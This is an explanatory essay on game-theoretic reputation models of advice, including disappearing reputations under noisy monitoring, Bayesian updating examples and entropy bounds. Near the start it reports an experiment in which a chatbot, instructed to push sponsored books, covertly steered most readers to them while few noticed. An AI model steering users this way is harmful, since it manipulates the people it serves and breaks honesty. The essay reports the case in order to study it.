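# Impermanent reputations and the need for verifiable feedback on advice

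## Advisors, reputations and feedback: the basic setting

In game theory, a reputation is what other people believe about someone's hidden character, based on what they have seen that person do. The theory began with firms that fight off competitors. Economists soon applied it to advice, where the hidden character is honesty. People who need advice usually know less than the advisor does, so they cannot tell from the advice alone whether it serves them. They can look at the advisor's record instead, but how much they can learn from it depends on how often, how soon and how accurately they find out whether earlier advice was right.

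Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, describes a typical case in which a cautious investor is deciding how much to put into a risky asset. His financial advisor knows more than he does about how the asset is likely to perform. She may want what is best for him, or she may have surplus stock of the asset to unload. He does not know which, and she could tell him to buy in either case.

An experiment with chatbots suggests that self-interest is hard to notice in a single conversation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a random fifth of the titles in a real e-book catalogue as sponsored, then asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to pick a book. Of those who used an ordinary search page with sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% chose a sponsored title, hardly more than chance. Of those who talked to a chatbot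 instructed to push the sponsored titles, 61.2% chose one, and fewer than a quarter of that group reported noticing any steering. Each reader did the task only once and had no earlier recommendations from the chatbot to judge it by.

### One round of advice

Each round begins with a state, which is the fact that the advice is about. In Morris's model, the state is whether an asset is good or bad, and both are equally likely. The advisor receives a private signal about the state that is right more often than not, and we assume here that it is right 80% of the time. She then sends a message, "buy" or "don't buy", to the investor, who is called the receiver. Under the payoffs that Morris assumes, the receiver's best action is to invest in proportion to the probability that the asset is good. After he acts, he learns the state, compares it with the message, and revises his opinion of the advisor.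 The next round has a new asset and the same advisor.

Feedback is any later evidence about the state that the receiver can compare with a message. Morris assumes that it always arrives immediately and without error, but for many receivers it is late, inaccurate or missing.

The messages in this model are cheap talk, which means they are free to send and not binding. Formally, payoffs depend on the state and the receiver's action but not on the message (Sobel, 2007, *Cheap Talk*). A product guarantee is different, because a seller of bad products loses money by offering one. Cheap talk has an effect only to the extent that the receiver believes it, and he doesn't have to. If he ignores every message, the advisor may as well send them at random, and if she does, he is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium.

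### Types and incentives

The theory represents the receiver's doubt by giving the advisor a type, a fixed characteristic that she knows and he does not. A commitment type follows the same rule in every round, whatever her incentives. The main example here is the honest advisor, who always reports her signal. A normal type does whatever serves her own interests over time. Here she is usually the biased advisor, who gains whenever the investor buys more.

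Some models do not treat honesty as a mechanical rule. Morris's good advisor shares the investor's interests, and for that very reason she may say "don't buy" against her own signal, to avoid looking biased and keep her influence for later. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020), in *A Reputation for Honesty*, study a player who chooses announcements strategically and whose only obligation is to act as announced. In Lashkery and Lukyanov (2026), *Reputation without a Control Group*, the adviser is known to be honest, but the quality of her assessments is uncertain.

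How much a biased advisor will give up today to be trusted tomorrow depends on her discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that she places on next round's payoff relative to this round's. An advisor with a discount factor of 0.9 values a dollar next round at 90 cents now.

An equilibrium (or Nash equilibrium) is a set of strategies in which each side does as well as it can, given what the other side does. In a game of advice, the receiver's estimate of how often a biased advisor lies must match how often she actually lies, and lying that often must be her best choice given his estimate.

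### How a reputation moves

Reputation can now have an exact meaning: it is the probability that the receiver currently gives to the advisor being the commitment type. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, use the word in this sense. Each new piece of evidence changes the probability by Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply in odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 75% is 3 to 1. The rule is then:

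new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the advisor is honest ÷ probability of the evidence if she is biased)

The quantity in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If honest advisors produce a piece of evidence more often than biased ones do, the ratio is above 1 and the evidence raises the advisor's reputation.

Suppose the investor initially believes there is a 75% chance that the advisor is honest. An honest advisor reports her signal. A biased advisor says "buy" after every good signal and after half of the bad ones, telling the truth otherwise to protect her reputation. (The half is an assumption for the arithmetic; in an equilibrium, her incentives would determine the fraction.) Now suppose the advisor says "buy" and the asset turns out to be bad. An honest advisor recommends a bad asset only when her signal is wrong, which happens 20% of the time. A biased advisor recommends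 it in those cases and in half of the remaining 80%, for a total of 60%. The likelihood ratio is 20/60, or one third, so the odds that the advisor is honest fall from 3:1 to 1:1, and her reputation falls from 75% to 50%.

| Message and state | Probability of the message in that state, honest advisor | Same, biased advisor | Likelihood ratio | Reputation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Buy", asset good | 80% | 90% | 0.89 | 73% |
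| "Buy", asset bad | 20% | 60% | 0.33 | 50% |
| "Don't buy", asset good | 20% | 10% | 2 | 86% |
| "Don't buy", asset bad | 80% | 40% | 2 | 86% |

Even a "buy" that proves right slightly lowers the advisor's reputation, because biased advisors say "buy" more often. Morris shows more generally that, in any informative equilibrium of the model's first round, the message that suits the biased advisor lowers the advisor's reputation and the opposite message raises it, whichever state is revealed.

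The advisor cares about these changes in her reputation because it determines how much her advice affects how the investor uses his money. Before she speaks, he thinks the asset has a 50% chance of being good. A "buy" recommendation raises that to 80% if he is certain she is honest, to 73% if her reputation is 75%, and to 68% if it is 50%.

### Where the idea came from

The treatment of reputation as a belief about types goes back to three 1982 papers written, in different combinations, by the economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson. Two of them addressed a puzzle posed by the game theorist Reinhard Selten. A chain store operates in many towns, and in each town in turn a competitor decides whether to enter. Fighting a competitor costs the store more than sharing the market. Intuition suggests that the store should still fight early entrants to deter later ones.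 But in the last town there is nobody left to deter, so the store will not fight. Fighting in the second-to-last town therefore achieves nothing, and the same reasoning runs back to the first town. In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, Milgrom and Roberts (1982) traced the paradox to the assumption that everyone knows exactly what kind of firm the store is. Under that assumption, the store's past behaviour does not help predict what it will do next.

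*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) shows that a small suspicion can reverse this result, if competitors think the store might be "strong", a type that gains from fighting. In the paper's example, the store's reputation, meaning the probability competitors assign to its being strong, starts at 10%, and a competitor breaks even when the chance of a fight is one half. An ordinary, "weak" store is then willing to fight in all but the last few towns. Competitors know this, so with a hundred towns the first 97 stay away. The 98th enters, and a weak store fights with probability one third. A strong store always fights, so a fight triples the odds that the store is strong, from 1:9 to 3:9, and raises its reputation from 10% to 25%.

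Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, applied the same device to a game in which each player does better in any single round by betraying the other, although both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. They allowed a small chance that one player can only play Tit-for-Tat, cooperating at first and then copying the opponent's previous move. With that chance, the number of rounds in which either player betrays the other has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the length of the game.

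Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled a person who must decide whether to trust an advisor whose motives are uncertain. The advisor becomes credible by supplying accurate and valuable information, and in some situations can then benefit from exploiting that credibility. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, replaced Sobel's perfectly informed advisors with ones whose information is noisy, and found that an opportunist could then mislead the public repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

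### What the receiver gets to see

Noise has this effect because it changes monitoring, the theory's term for what a receiver observes of the other side's behaviour. Monitoring is perfect if he sees the behaviour itself, and imperfect if he sees only signals that different behaviour could also have produced. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, use the example of a firm that puts high or low effort into its product. If customers can see the effort, a single lapse proves that the firm is not the type that always works hard, but if they see only an imperfect signal of it, a poor result may be bad luck.

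An advisor's behaviour is how she turns her signal into a message, and the receiver rarely sees the signal. Monitoring can therefore be imperfect even when he learns the state exactly. In the example above, honest advisors recommend one bad asset in five, so a bad recommendation lowers the reputation only from 75% to 50%. If the advisor's signal were never wrong, an honest advisor would never recommend a bad asset, and one such recommendation would lower the reputation to zero.

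Feedback about the state adds difficulties of its own, and four defects are worth keeping apart because they damage learning in different ways.

*Error* means that the feedback sometimes indicates the wrong state. For example, a sound asset can fall in price in a bad year. If the price a year later matches the asset's true quality only 75% of the time, a "buy" followed by a fall lowers the advisor's reputation from 75% to 61%. Knowing for certain that the asset was bad would have lowered it to 50%.

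*Rarity* means that feedback arrives only in some rounds. Lashkery and Lukyanov's model includes an occasional review of the advisor's warnings, and most rounds produce no finding. A round without a finding leaves the reputation unchanged, because good and poor advisors are equally likely to have one. Rarity of this kind slows learning but does not make a finding less informative. Rarity is a bigger problem if the chance of a check depends on what the advisor said or how the receiver responded, because the checked cases may then differ from the rest.

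With *delay*, the evidence is just as strong but arrives after the receiver has acted on further advice. If each verdict takes ten rounds, a biased advisor can mislead him ten times before the first case counts against her. The prospect of being caught also deters her less. At a discount factor of 0.9, a loss ten rounds away weighs about 35% as much as the same loss today.

*Absence* means that no evidence about the state ever arrives. Advice on what to buy often comes close to this, because a shopper who buys one product seldom learns how well the alternative would have worked. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, found that 79% of the ChatGPT responses that recommended products expressed a first-person preference for one of them, and it is hard to say what later event would show such a preference to be right or wrong. A receiver without feedback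 can still learn something from the messages. In the investor's case, a "buy" without feedback lowers the advisor's reputation from 75% to 67% because biased advisors say "buy" more often, and the drop is the same whether the advice was good or bad.

This setting raises two questions. The first is whether a biased advisor can keep a reputation for honesty that it gained by imitating an honest one. A patient advisor can count on benefiting greatly from such a reputation early on, but Cripps and colleagues proved that under imperfect monitoring the reputation eventually disappears if the observations are good enough to distinguish honest and biased advisors. The second is what a receiver can learn about an advisor when nobody checks the answers, or when the checks are wrong, rare or late.

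## Why noisy observation makes a reputation disappear

A biased advisor who imitates an honest one gives something up in each round to benefit in later rounds. Cripps and colleagues study that sacrifice in a game where each side has two choices. *Reputation Effects* (Mailath, 2007) describes the same game as one between a firm and its customers, who judge the firm's effort by whether they get a good meal. Suppose the firm is a cook who runs the same restaurant forever and serves one new customer each evening. She chooses high or low effort, and the customer, who can't see into the kitchen, orders either the expensive dish or the cheap one. High effort corresponds to honest advice, and ordering the expensive dish corresponds to acting on the advice.

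### A cook and her customers

The table gives the payoffs for one evening, with the cook's first.

| | Customer orders the expensive dish | Customer orders the cheap dish |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The cook earns 1 more from low effort than from high effort, whatever the customer orders. The customer prefers the expensive dish if he thinks the chance of high effort is above one half. (If that chance is x, the expensive dish is worth 3x to him and the cheap one 2x + (1 − x) = 1 + x.) If they met only once, the cook would slack, and the customer would expect this and order the cheap dish, so she would earn 1. This is the only Nash equilibrium of the one-evening game. If she could bind herself to high effort and the customer knew it, she would earn 2, her commitment payoff.

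Later customers know which dishes earlier customers ordered and whether the meals were good, but they never learn how hard the cook worked. Suppose a meal is good with probability p = 0.9 after high effort and q = 0.3 after low effort.

Even if everybody knows that the cook cares only about her own payoff, she can earn more than 1 if she is patient, because customers can make their orders depend on recent meals. But noise makes this arrangement expensive for her. Slacking lowers the chance of a good meal by p − q = 0.6. To cancel the saving of 1, a bad meal must therefore cost her at least 1/0.6, or about 1.67, in later business. A cook who works hard still serves a bad meal one evening in ten, so she loses about 0.17 per evening on average to penalties for bad luck. The most she can average is

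2 − (1 − p)/(p − q) ≈ 1.83.

Now suppose customers see some chance, however small, that the cook is a commitment type who works hard every evening. We call her the committed cook, and we call a cook with the payoffs in the table the normal cook. A result that the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine published in 1992 implies that, as of the first evening, a sufficiently patient normal cook expects an average payoff of nearly 2 or more in every equilibrium of this game. This is above the ceiling of 1.83. Cripps and colleagues started from this result and asked what happens to the reputation itself after many evenings.

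### The theorem

Their answer, which Cripps and colleagues published in the journal *Econometrica* in 2004, rests on three assumptions.

The first is full support, which means that every signal is possible after every combination of choices. In the restaurant, the cook can produce a good or bad meal at either level of effort, so no single meal proves how hard the cook worked.

The second condition is identification. Given enough observations, a customer must be able to infer any fixed rule of behaviour from the frequencies of the signals, including a rule that randomises. If the cook works hard a fraction x of the time, the share of good meals is 0.3 + 0.6x, so a customer who finds 60% good meals in a long record can infer that x is one half. Formally, we list the probabilities of the signals after each level of effort as a column, here (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7), and require these columns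 to be linearly independent whatever the customer orders, so that no column equals a weighted sum of the others. A third effort level that produced good meals 60% of the time would violate the condition, because customers couldn't distinguish it from an even mixture of high and low effort.

The last assumption is that the customer has exactly one best reply to the commitment type's behaviour, and that the behaviour and this reply together are not a Nash equilibrium of the one-evening game. High effort meets both requirements. The expensive dish is the only best reply to it, and a normal cook whose customer orders that dish would rather slack and earn 3 than work hard and earn 2.

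Write μₜ for the cook's reputation on evening t. Under these assumptions, Cripps and colleagues proved the following (their Theorem 1):

*In any Nash equilibrium of the game with uncertainty about types, if the long-run player is the normal type, μₜ converges to 0 almost surely.*

"Almost surely" means with probability one. The starting reputation can be anything strictly between 0 and 1, and the discount factor anything below 1. Samuelson (2012) notes in the lecture slides *Reputations* that the result does not depend on the discount factor approaching a limit. If the cook is committed, her reputation converges to 1 instead, so customers learn the truth in either case.

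The reputation converges to zero but never reaches it, because either type could have produced any finite run of meals. A lucky streak can raise it for a while. Cripps and colleagues point out that the opportunist's type also eventually becomes known in Benabou and Laroque's market model, at least in equilibria where behaviour depends only on the current reputation.

In equilibrium, the normal cook loses her reputation because keeping it eventually stops being worth the effort. The theorem does not imply that imitation would fail if she kept it up. If she worked hard every evening for ever, she would produce the same kind of record as a committed cook, and her reputation would go to 1. *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (2020) makes this distinction when it compares its own results with the theorem. In that paper's model, a player who imitates the commitment type in every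 period can keep a long-run payoff close to the commitment payoff. This is consistent with the theorem, because the player's equilibrium strategy need not be permanent imitation.

### Why she stops working hard

The reason is easiest to see in equilibria where everyone's behaviour depends only on the current reputation, called Markov perfect equilibria. Suppose that at some reputation the normal cook were certain to work hard. Customers would then expect the same effort from both types, so tonight's meal would leave the reputation unchanged whether it was good or bad. Tomorrow's customer would order the same dish in either case, so the cook would have no reason to work hard tonight. In these equilibria she must therefore slack with some probability every evening, so every meal gives customers some information about her type.

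Even rare slacking can ruin a reputation over time. Suppose a normal cook works hard 95% of the time, and customers know this about normal cooks. She serves good meals 87% of the time, compared with 90% for a committed cook. Each good meal multiplies the odds that she is committed by 90/87, or about 1.03, and each bad one multiplies them by 10/13, or about 0.77. After a thousand evenings with 870 good meals and 130 bad ones, the odds are about 1% of what they were at the start. If customers were 75% sure at first that she was committed, they are now about 3% sure.

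Not all equilibria are this simple. Customers might respond to particular sequences of meals, and the cook might take her own past effort into account. The general proof covers all of these cases by assuming that, with some positive probability, a normal cook's reputation does not go to zero, and then deriving a contradiction.

**Beliefs settle down.** Customers always expect tomorrow's reputation to equal today's on average. If they expected it to be higher, they should already have raised it. Suppose the reputation is 75% and a normal cook works hard half the time. Customers then expect a good meal with probability 82.5%. A good meal would raise the reputation to 81.8% and a bad one would lower it to 42.9%, and the average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 75%. A sequence with this property is called a martingale, and a martingale that stays between two fixed bounds,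 here 0 and 1, converges with probability one. So on almost every history, no single meal eventually changes the reputation by more than a tiny amount.

**A surviving reputation requires the types to look alike.** Bayes' rule implies a minimum size for these changes. Whichever of the two possible meals would move the reputation more, it must move it by at least

μₜ(1 − μₜ) × (the difference between the two types' chances of a good meal).

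In the example, this minimum is 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.3, or about 6 percentage points, and a bad meal actually lowers the reputation by 32 points. Since the changes shrink to zero, the product must too. So either the reputation goes to 0 or 1, or the difference between the types disappears.

A normal cook's reputation cannot go to 1. In the example, a good meal multiplies the odds that she is committed by 1.5, and a bad one multiplies them by 0.25. A normal cook serves good meals 60% of the time, so the average multiplier is 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 1. The same is true for any other effort rate that customers correctly expect. The odds therefore have a constant average when the cook is normal, and because they are never negative, they can't go to infinity with positive probability. If the reputation doesn't go to zero either, the two types' chances of serving a good meal must become equal. By identification,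 this means that customers come to expect high effort from the normal cook too.

Mailath and Samuelson present a more recent proof by the economist Olivier Gossner that makes this step quantitative. It uses relative entropy, the expected log-likelihood ratio per observation, which measures how fast observations separate two hypotheses. An evening is distinctive if the customers' forecast of the meal differs from their forecast for a committed cook by at least ε, where ε is the sum of the differences in the probabilities of a good and a bad meal. If the cook is normal, the expected sum of μₜ² over all distinctive evenings is at most −2 ln(1 − μ₀)/ε², where μ₀ is her starting reputation. For a starting reputation of 50% and a difference of five percentage points in the chance of a good meal (so ε = 0.1), the limit is 139. If the reputation never fell below 50%, each distinctive evening would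 add at least 0.25 to the sum, so there could be at most about 555 of them on average. After that, either the reputation is lower or customers expect almost the same meals from both types.

**Customers stop reacting to bad meals.** If they expect high effort from both types, they order the expensive dish without needing to know which type they face. Small doubts don't change this, because the expensive dish is their only best reply to high effort. In this game, they keep ordering it as long as they think the chance of high effort is above one half.

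**The cook realises this and slacks.** She has seen every meal and order that the customers know about, and she also knows how hard she worked. If the reputation survives, she eventually becomes almost certain that customers will order the expensive dish for a long time, whatever she serves tonight. Slacking saves her 1 immediately, and discounting limits how much she can lose later. If tonight's meal has no effect on the next 32 orders, the most she could lose each evening after that is 3, the largest difference between any two of her payoffs in the table. At a discount factor of 0.9, losing 3 every evening from then on would be worth only 0.93 to her today, which is less than the 1 she saves by slacking.

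This step requires discounting. Without it, a small change in beliefs that affected behaviour only in the distant future could still matter a great deal to her payoff, as Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) explain in *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships*.

Customers know the normal cook's incentives, so they can predict that she will slack. But her reputation could survive only if they expected her to work hard, so it must go to zero. The proof is difficult because customers don't know everything the cook knows. It has to show that they think she is very likely to be nearly certain of their trust. To show this, it uses the fact that she always has at least as much information as they do.

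### Reputations that can last

If customers could see the cook's effort, a reputation could last forever. In one equilibrium, both types work hard every evening, and customers order the expensive dish until they see a lapse. A single lapse proves that the cook is normal, and customers order the cheap dish from then on. By lapsing, she would earn 3 once and 1 on every later evening, instead of 2 every evening. Lapsing isn't worthwhile if her discount factor is at least one half. Since both types behave identically, customers learn nothing about which type she is, and her reputation doesn't change.

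The same threat doesn't work if customers see only the meals, because a bad meal is not proof of slacking. Customers also have no interest in punishing the cook, since each eats there once and orders what is best for him that evening. As long as the reputation is above 50%, the expensive dish is best for him, even if he is sure that a normal cook would slack. At lower reputations, customers can switch to the cheap dish after a bad meal, but this makes sense for them only if they expect a normal cook to slack during the punishment. A committed cook would keep working hard, so the meals served during the punishment help customers learn which type the cook is.

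Visible effort does not preserve a reputation if the commitment type randomises. In an example from Cripps and colleagues, that type works hard with probability 3/4 each evening. Even if customers can see into the kitchen, an evening of low effort could come from either type, so the theorem still applies. Mailath and Samuelson acknowledge that lasting reputations are easy to construct under perfect monitoring, but they find it "somewhat discomforting" to rely on equilibria that have no counterpart once there is noise. Their worry seems reasonable, because small amounts of noise are hard to exclude in practice.

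Under noise, a reputation can still last if customers have more than one best reply to the commitment type. Suppose the commitment type tosses a fair coin every evening to decide whether to work hard. A customer who expects this is indifferent between the two dishes, so he is willing to let his order depend on the previous meal. At a discount factor of 0.9, customers could order the expensive dish every time after a good meal and 7.4% of the time after a bad one. For a normal cook, working hard lowers her payoff by 1 tonight. It also raises the chance of a good meal by 0.6, and therefore the chance that tomorrow's customer orders the expensive dish by about 0.56. That order is worth 2 more to her than an order for the cheap dish, so her expected gain tomorrow is about 1.11, or exactly 1 after discounting. She is therefore indifferent between working hard and not, and is willing to toss a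 fair coin too. Customers then can't distinguish her from the commitment type by her meals, so her reputation never changes.

For this to work, the probability of an expensive order must be higher after a good meal than after a bad one by 1/[2δ(p − q)], where δ is the discount factor. A difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so Cripps and colleagues require the cook to care enough about tomorrow's order that δ is above 1/[2(p − q)], which is about 0.83 here.

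This exception depends on the coin being exactly fair. If the commitment type works hard 51% of the time, the expensive dish is again the customer's only best reply, and a normal cook cannot keep a reputation for being that type.

A reputation can also last if it is for behaviour that is already an equilibrium. If the commitment type always slacks, a normal cook can slack every evening too. Customers then never find out which type they have, but they should order the cheap dish either way. For advice, the useful version of this exception is an advisor who has no reason to lie to a receiver who trusts her, so her reputation for honesty can last.

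Identification also matters, because if good meals were equally likely after high and low effort, the record would contain no information about the cook. Her reputation would stay at its starting value forever, even though a normal cook would slack every evening.

Finally, the customers in the theorem know the whole record and interpret it correctly. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026) contrast this with online platforms, where buyers usually see only an overall score. In their model, a seller of refurbished phones gains credit each time he admits that a phone is faulty, but loses credit for a lie only if somebody detects it. Buyers treat the score as the seller's true rate of honesty. Suppose he lies about half of his faulty phones and buyers detect one lie in five. Under the model's updating rule, his score settles around 83% and stays there as long as he behaves this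 way, although his true rate is 50%. If buyers knew the detection rate and corrected for it, he would gain nothing from managing the score.

### What happens once the reputation is gone

Behaviour changes along with beliefs. The continuation strategies at evening t are what the cook and her customers will do from then on, given the public record so far. Cripps and colleagues' Theorem 2 shows that if the cook is normal, every limit of these strategies as t grows is, with probability one, a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game in which everyone knows her type. In the example, a patient cook's payoff from that point on is therefore between 1 and about 1.83, and she can earn close to 2 only while her reputation lasts.

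Even when everyone knows that the cook is normal, she doesn't have to slack every evening. If she is patient enough, coin-tossing is also an equilibrium, because customers' orders depend on how good the last meal was. Customers may therefore still get high effort half the time. Similarly, an advisor could still have an incentive to be truthful after losing her reputation if the receiver's later behaviour depended on how well her advice turned out.

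But a complete collapse is possible. Cripps and colleagues' Theorem 3 covers any one-round equilibrium in which each side would lose by changing its action alone, such as low effort with the cheap dish. For any such equilibrium, they construct an equilibrium of the full game in which play eventually settles on it for good, with probability as close to 1 as we like if the cook is normal. Their proof needs a continuity condition on payoffs when the initial reputation is very small. They suspect this condition is unnecessary but could not prove it.

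Mailath and Samuelson discuss a case in which the early and late stages differ especially sharply. Suppose meals are noisier, with a good meal two thirds of the time after high effort and one third of the time after low effort. The formula for the best payoff without uncertainty about types then gives 2 − (1/3)/(1/3), which is 1. If everyone knows that the cook is normal, the only outcome in sequential equilibrium, a stricter version of Nash equilibrium, is low effort and the cheap dish every evening. If customers think she might be committed, a patient enough normal cook can expect an average payoff of at least 1.75 at the start. Yet in some equilibria with this payoff, she almost certainly ends up making low effort every evening. This is possible because she values the early evenings more and the collapse may come late.

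### More complicated commitment types

The theorem extends to cases where customers consider many commitment types, even infinitely many, as long as the types are countable and each repeats its own fixed rule. Cripps and colleagues first show that no two commitment types can both keep a positive probability for ever, because each produces its own frequency of good meals. They then use the original argument to show that a normal cook eventually loses her reputation for being any type to which customers have a single best reply, if that type's behaviour is not part of a one-round equilibrium. This covers the cook who always works hard and the one who works hard 90% of the time, but not the coin-tosser, so customers could go on suspecting that a normal cook is a coin-tosser.

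A commitment type may also follow a rule that reacts to what has happened. The result then requires the rule to depend only on the public record and to use a finite number of mixtures of effort. The rule as a whole must also be "never an equilibrium strategy in the long run", a condition that replaces the one on one-round equilibrium. This means that, after some date, a normal cook could always gain at least some fixed amount by departing from the rule if customers were responding to it as well as they could.

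For example, suppose the commitment type works hard on even evenings and slacks on odd ones. Customers who believed the cook was this type would order the expensive dish on even evenings and the cheap one on odd ones. A normal cook would then gain by slacking on even evenings too, so a reputation for alternating disappears.

Suppose instead that the commitment type works hard until she serves her first bad meal and slacks for ever afterwards. With the original probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, a normal cook is willing to follow the same rule if her discount factor is at least two thirds, because hard work helps postpone the bad meal that would end her good business. If she does, customers never learn which type she is. This reputation can last for ever, but it is of little use to later customers, because even with high effort the first bad meal comes on the tenth evening on average, after which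 she slacks.

All of this assumes that each receiver comes only once. A receiver who returns to the same advisor may have reasons not to do what is best for him today, such as experimenting to learn more about her. The 2004 theorem covers returning receivers only under the extra condition that every action the receiver might take in equilibrium has at least some fixed minimum probability. Cripps and colleagues later called this result unsatisfactory. Their follow-up paper removed the condition and also showed that reputations disappear when the advisor cannot tell what the receiver currently thinks of her.

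## How long a reputation lasts and what can renew it

The normal cook almost certainly loses her reputation in the end, yet Fudenberg and Levine's result guarantees her an average payoff of nearly 2 in the same equilibria if she is patient enough. The guarantee applies to her expected payoff as of the first evening, and it holds because customers can underestimate a hard-working cook only a limited number of times.

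### How long it takes to win customers over

Suppose customers initially believe there is only a 1% chance that the cook is committed, and she considers working hard every evening. Some early customers may expect low effort and order the cheap dish, which leaves her with 0 for the evening. Whether working hard is worthwhile depends on how many such evenings she faces.

Gossner (2011), in *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation*, introduced a way of counting them with relative entropy. The customers' forecast of the whole record of meals is a weighted average of two forecasts, one for a committed cook and one for a normal cook. The first has a weight of 1%, so customers give every possible record at least 1% of the probability it has under constant hard work. The logarithm of the ratio between the true probability and theirs therefore never exceeds −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. Relative entropy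 adds up from one evening to the next, which gives a limit on all their forecasting errors together:

expected total prediction error ≤ −ln μ₀

Here μ₀ is the starting reputation, and the error on one evening is the relative entropy between the true chances of a good and a bad meal and the customer's forecast of them. A customer orders the cheap dish only if he thinks the chance of high effort is at most one half. He then expects a good meal with a probability of at most 60%, when the true figure is 90%, so his error is at least

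0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.226.

Dividing 4.6 by 0.226 gives about 20. If the cook works hard every evening, she can therefore expect at most about 20 cheap orders, in any equilibrium and however long the restaurant stays open.

The starting reputation affects this limit only through its logarithm, so halving it adds three evenings. Even with a starting reputation of one in a million, the limit is 61. The quality of the observations matters more. If customers could see the cook's effort, the error on an evening with a cheap order would be at least ln 2, or 0.69, and the limit would be below 7. If a good meal had a probability of two thirds after high effort and one third after low effort, the limit would be 81.

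Each cheap order lowers the cook's payoff by 2, and no single evening has a weight of more than 1 − δ in her average payoff, where δ is the discount factor. Working hard every evening therefore earns her at least 2 − 40.7(1 − δ). This bound is 1.96 when δ is 0.999 and 1.59 when δ is 0.99, but at 0.9 it is negative and therefore uninformative. Her equilibrium payoff must be at least as high as the bound, because she could always choose to work hard every evening. Mailath and Samuelson stress that this one commitment type is the only type whose probability matters for the bound, even though customers may also suspect her of being any number of stranger types.

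### Patience and time

If everybody knows that the cook is normal, she can earn at most about 1.83. At a discount factor of 0.99, the guarantee exceeds that amount only if her reputation is above 15%. At 0.999, her reputation only has to be above about one in 150 million.

The same calculation applies on any later evening, using the cook's current reputation instead of her starting one. Fudenberg and Levine ask how patient a cook with a given reputation must be. The theorem on disappearing reputations instead concerns a cook of fixed patience, whose reputation eventually falls too low for the guarantee to be worth anything to her. A run of good meals can raise her reputation enough to restore the guarantee for a time, but such recoveries become less and less likely.

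The eventual loss of her reputation may hardly matter to the cook on the first evening. At a discount factor of 0.99, the evenings after the 270th contribute only 7% of her average payoff. Mailath and Samuelson give two reasons to care about the loss anyway. An observer often comes across a relationship already under way and doesn't know its age, and a social planner may care about late customers as much as early ones. The second reason seems especially strong for advice, because someone who consults an advisor late in the advisor's career gets no benefit from the advisor's early honesty.

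### How fast a reputation falls

The speed depends on how often the normal cook slacks. If she does so on 10% of evenings, and customers know that normal cooks do, she serves good meals 84% of the time instead of 90%. The logarithm of the odds that she is committed then falls by an average of

0.84 ln(0.84/0.90) + 0.16 ln(0.16/0.10) ≈ 0.017

per evening. Going from even odds to 1:99 means a fall of ln 99, or about 4.6, which takes around 270 evenings.

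| Share of evenings with low effort | Share of good meals | Average fall in log odds per evening | Evenings needed to go from 50% to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89.4% | 0.0002 | 23,000 |
| 5% | 87% | 0.0046 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 84% | 0.017 | 270 |
| 20% | 78% | 0.062 | 74 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.31 | 15 |

When a cook rarely slacks, halving the rate of slacking roughly quadruples the time customers stay unsure about the cook. A cook who slacks on one evening in a hundred could keep them unsure for more than sixty years.

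In an equilibrium, however, the rate can change with the cook's reputation and with the meals she has recently served. If she slacked with probability 1/t on evening t, the falls in log odds would add up to a finite total and customers would never find out what she is. The disappearance theorem rules this out, since a cook whose customers had stopped reacting to bad meals would want to slack more. But the theorem doesn't limit how long customers take to find out. In principle, for any length of time, there could have been an equilibrium in which they took that long.

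Cripps and colleagues closed this gap in a follow-up paper published in 2007. They proved that for any small number ε, there is a single date T after which, in every Nash equilibrium, a normal cook's reputation stays below ε with probability above 1 − ε. If there were no such date, there would be equilibria in which reputations last longer and longer, and some sequence of these would converge to an equilibrium with a permanent reputation, which the earlier theorem rules out. This argument does not establish how late T is, and T may be very late if the cook is patient.

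A similar argument covers restaurants that close on a date everybody knows. If observation is noisy and the closing date is far enough away, the reputation is gone by some time T that doesn't depend on how far away the date is, so most of a long game takes place without it. In Kreps and Wilson's chain-store game, by contrast, every competitor can see whether the store fought, and an ordinary store keeps up its reputation for toughness until the last few towns.

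The same paper deals with a receiver who returns repeatedly and whose opinion the long-run player cannot work out. For example, the receiver may be a firm that draws conclusions from market prices that depend on its own output, which nobody else sees. Cripps and colleagues show that the hidden opinion doesn't protect a reputation, provided the long-run player can learn about the receiver's behaviour from the signals. An opportunist needs to know when she has won the receiver's trust to know when it is safe to exploit it, but she gradually learns from his behaviour whatever in his private experience keeps affecting it, and she no longer needs to know anything that has stopped affecting it.

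### News that does not depend on behaviour

Receivers sometimes learn about a person's character from sources other than her work, such as a remark by a former colleague. Such news arrives however well she behaves, so it can reduce the value of building a reputation. Mailath and Samuelson examine this in a version of the restaurant game in which customers see the cook's effort and also receive news about her type every evening. If the news is right 60% of the time, a very patient normal cook is still guaranteed an average payoff of about 1.77. At 70% the guarantee is 1.02, hardly more than the 1 she can get by always slacking, and above 78% it disappears. Some of the guarantee remains when the news is moderately accurate because her work can outweigh it. Once customers expect her to slack, an evening of hard work surprises them and raises her reputation sharply.

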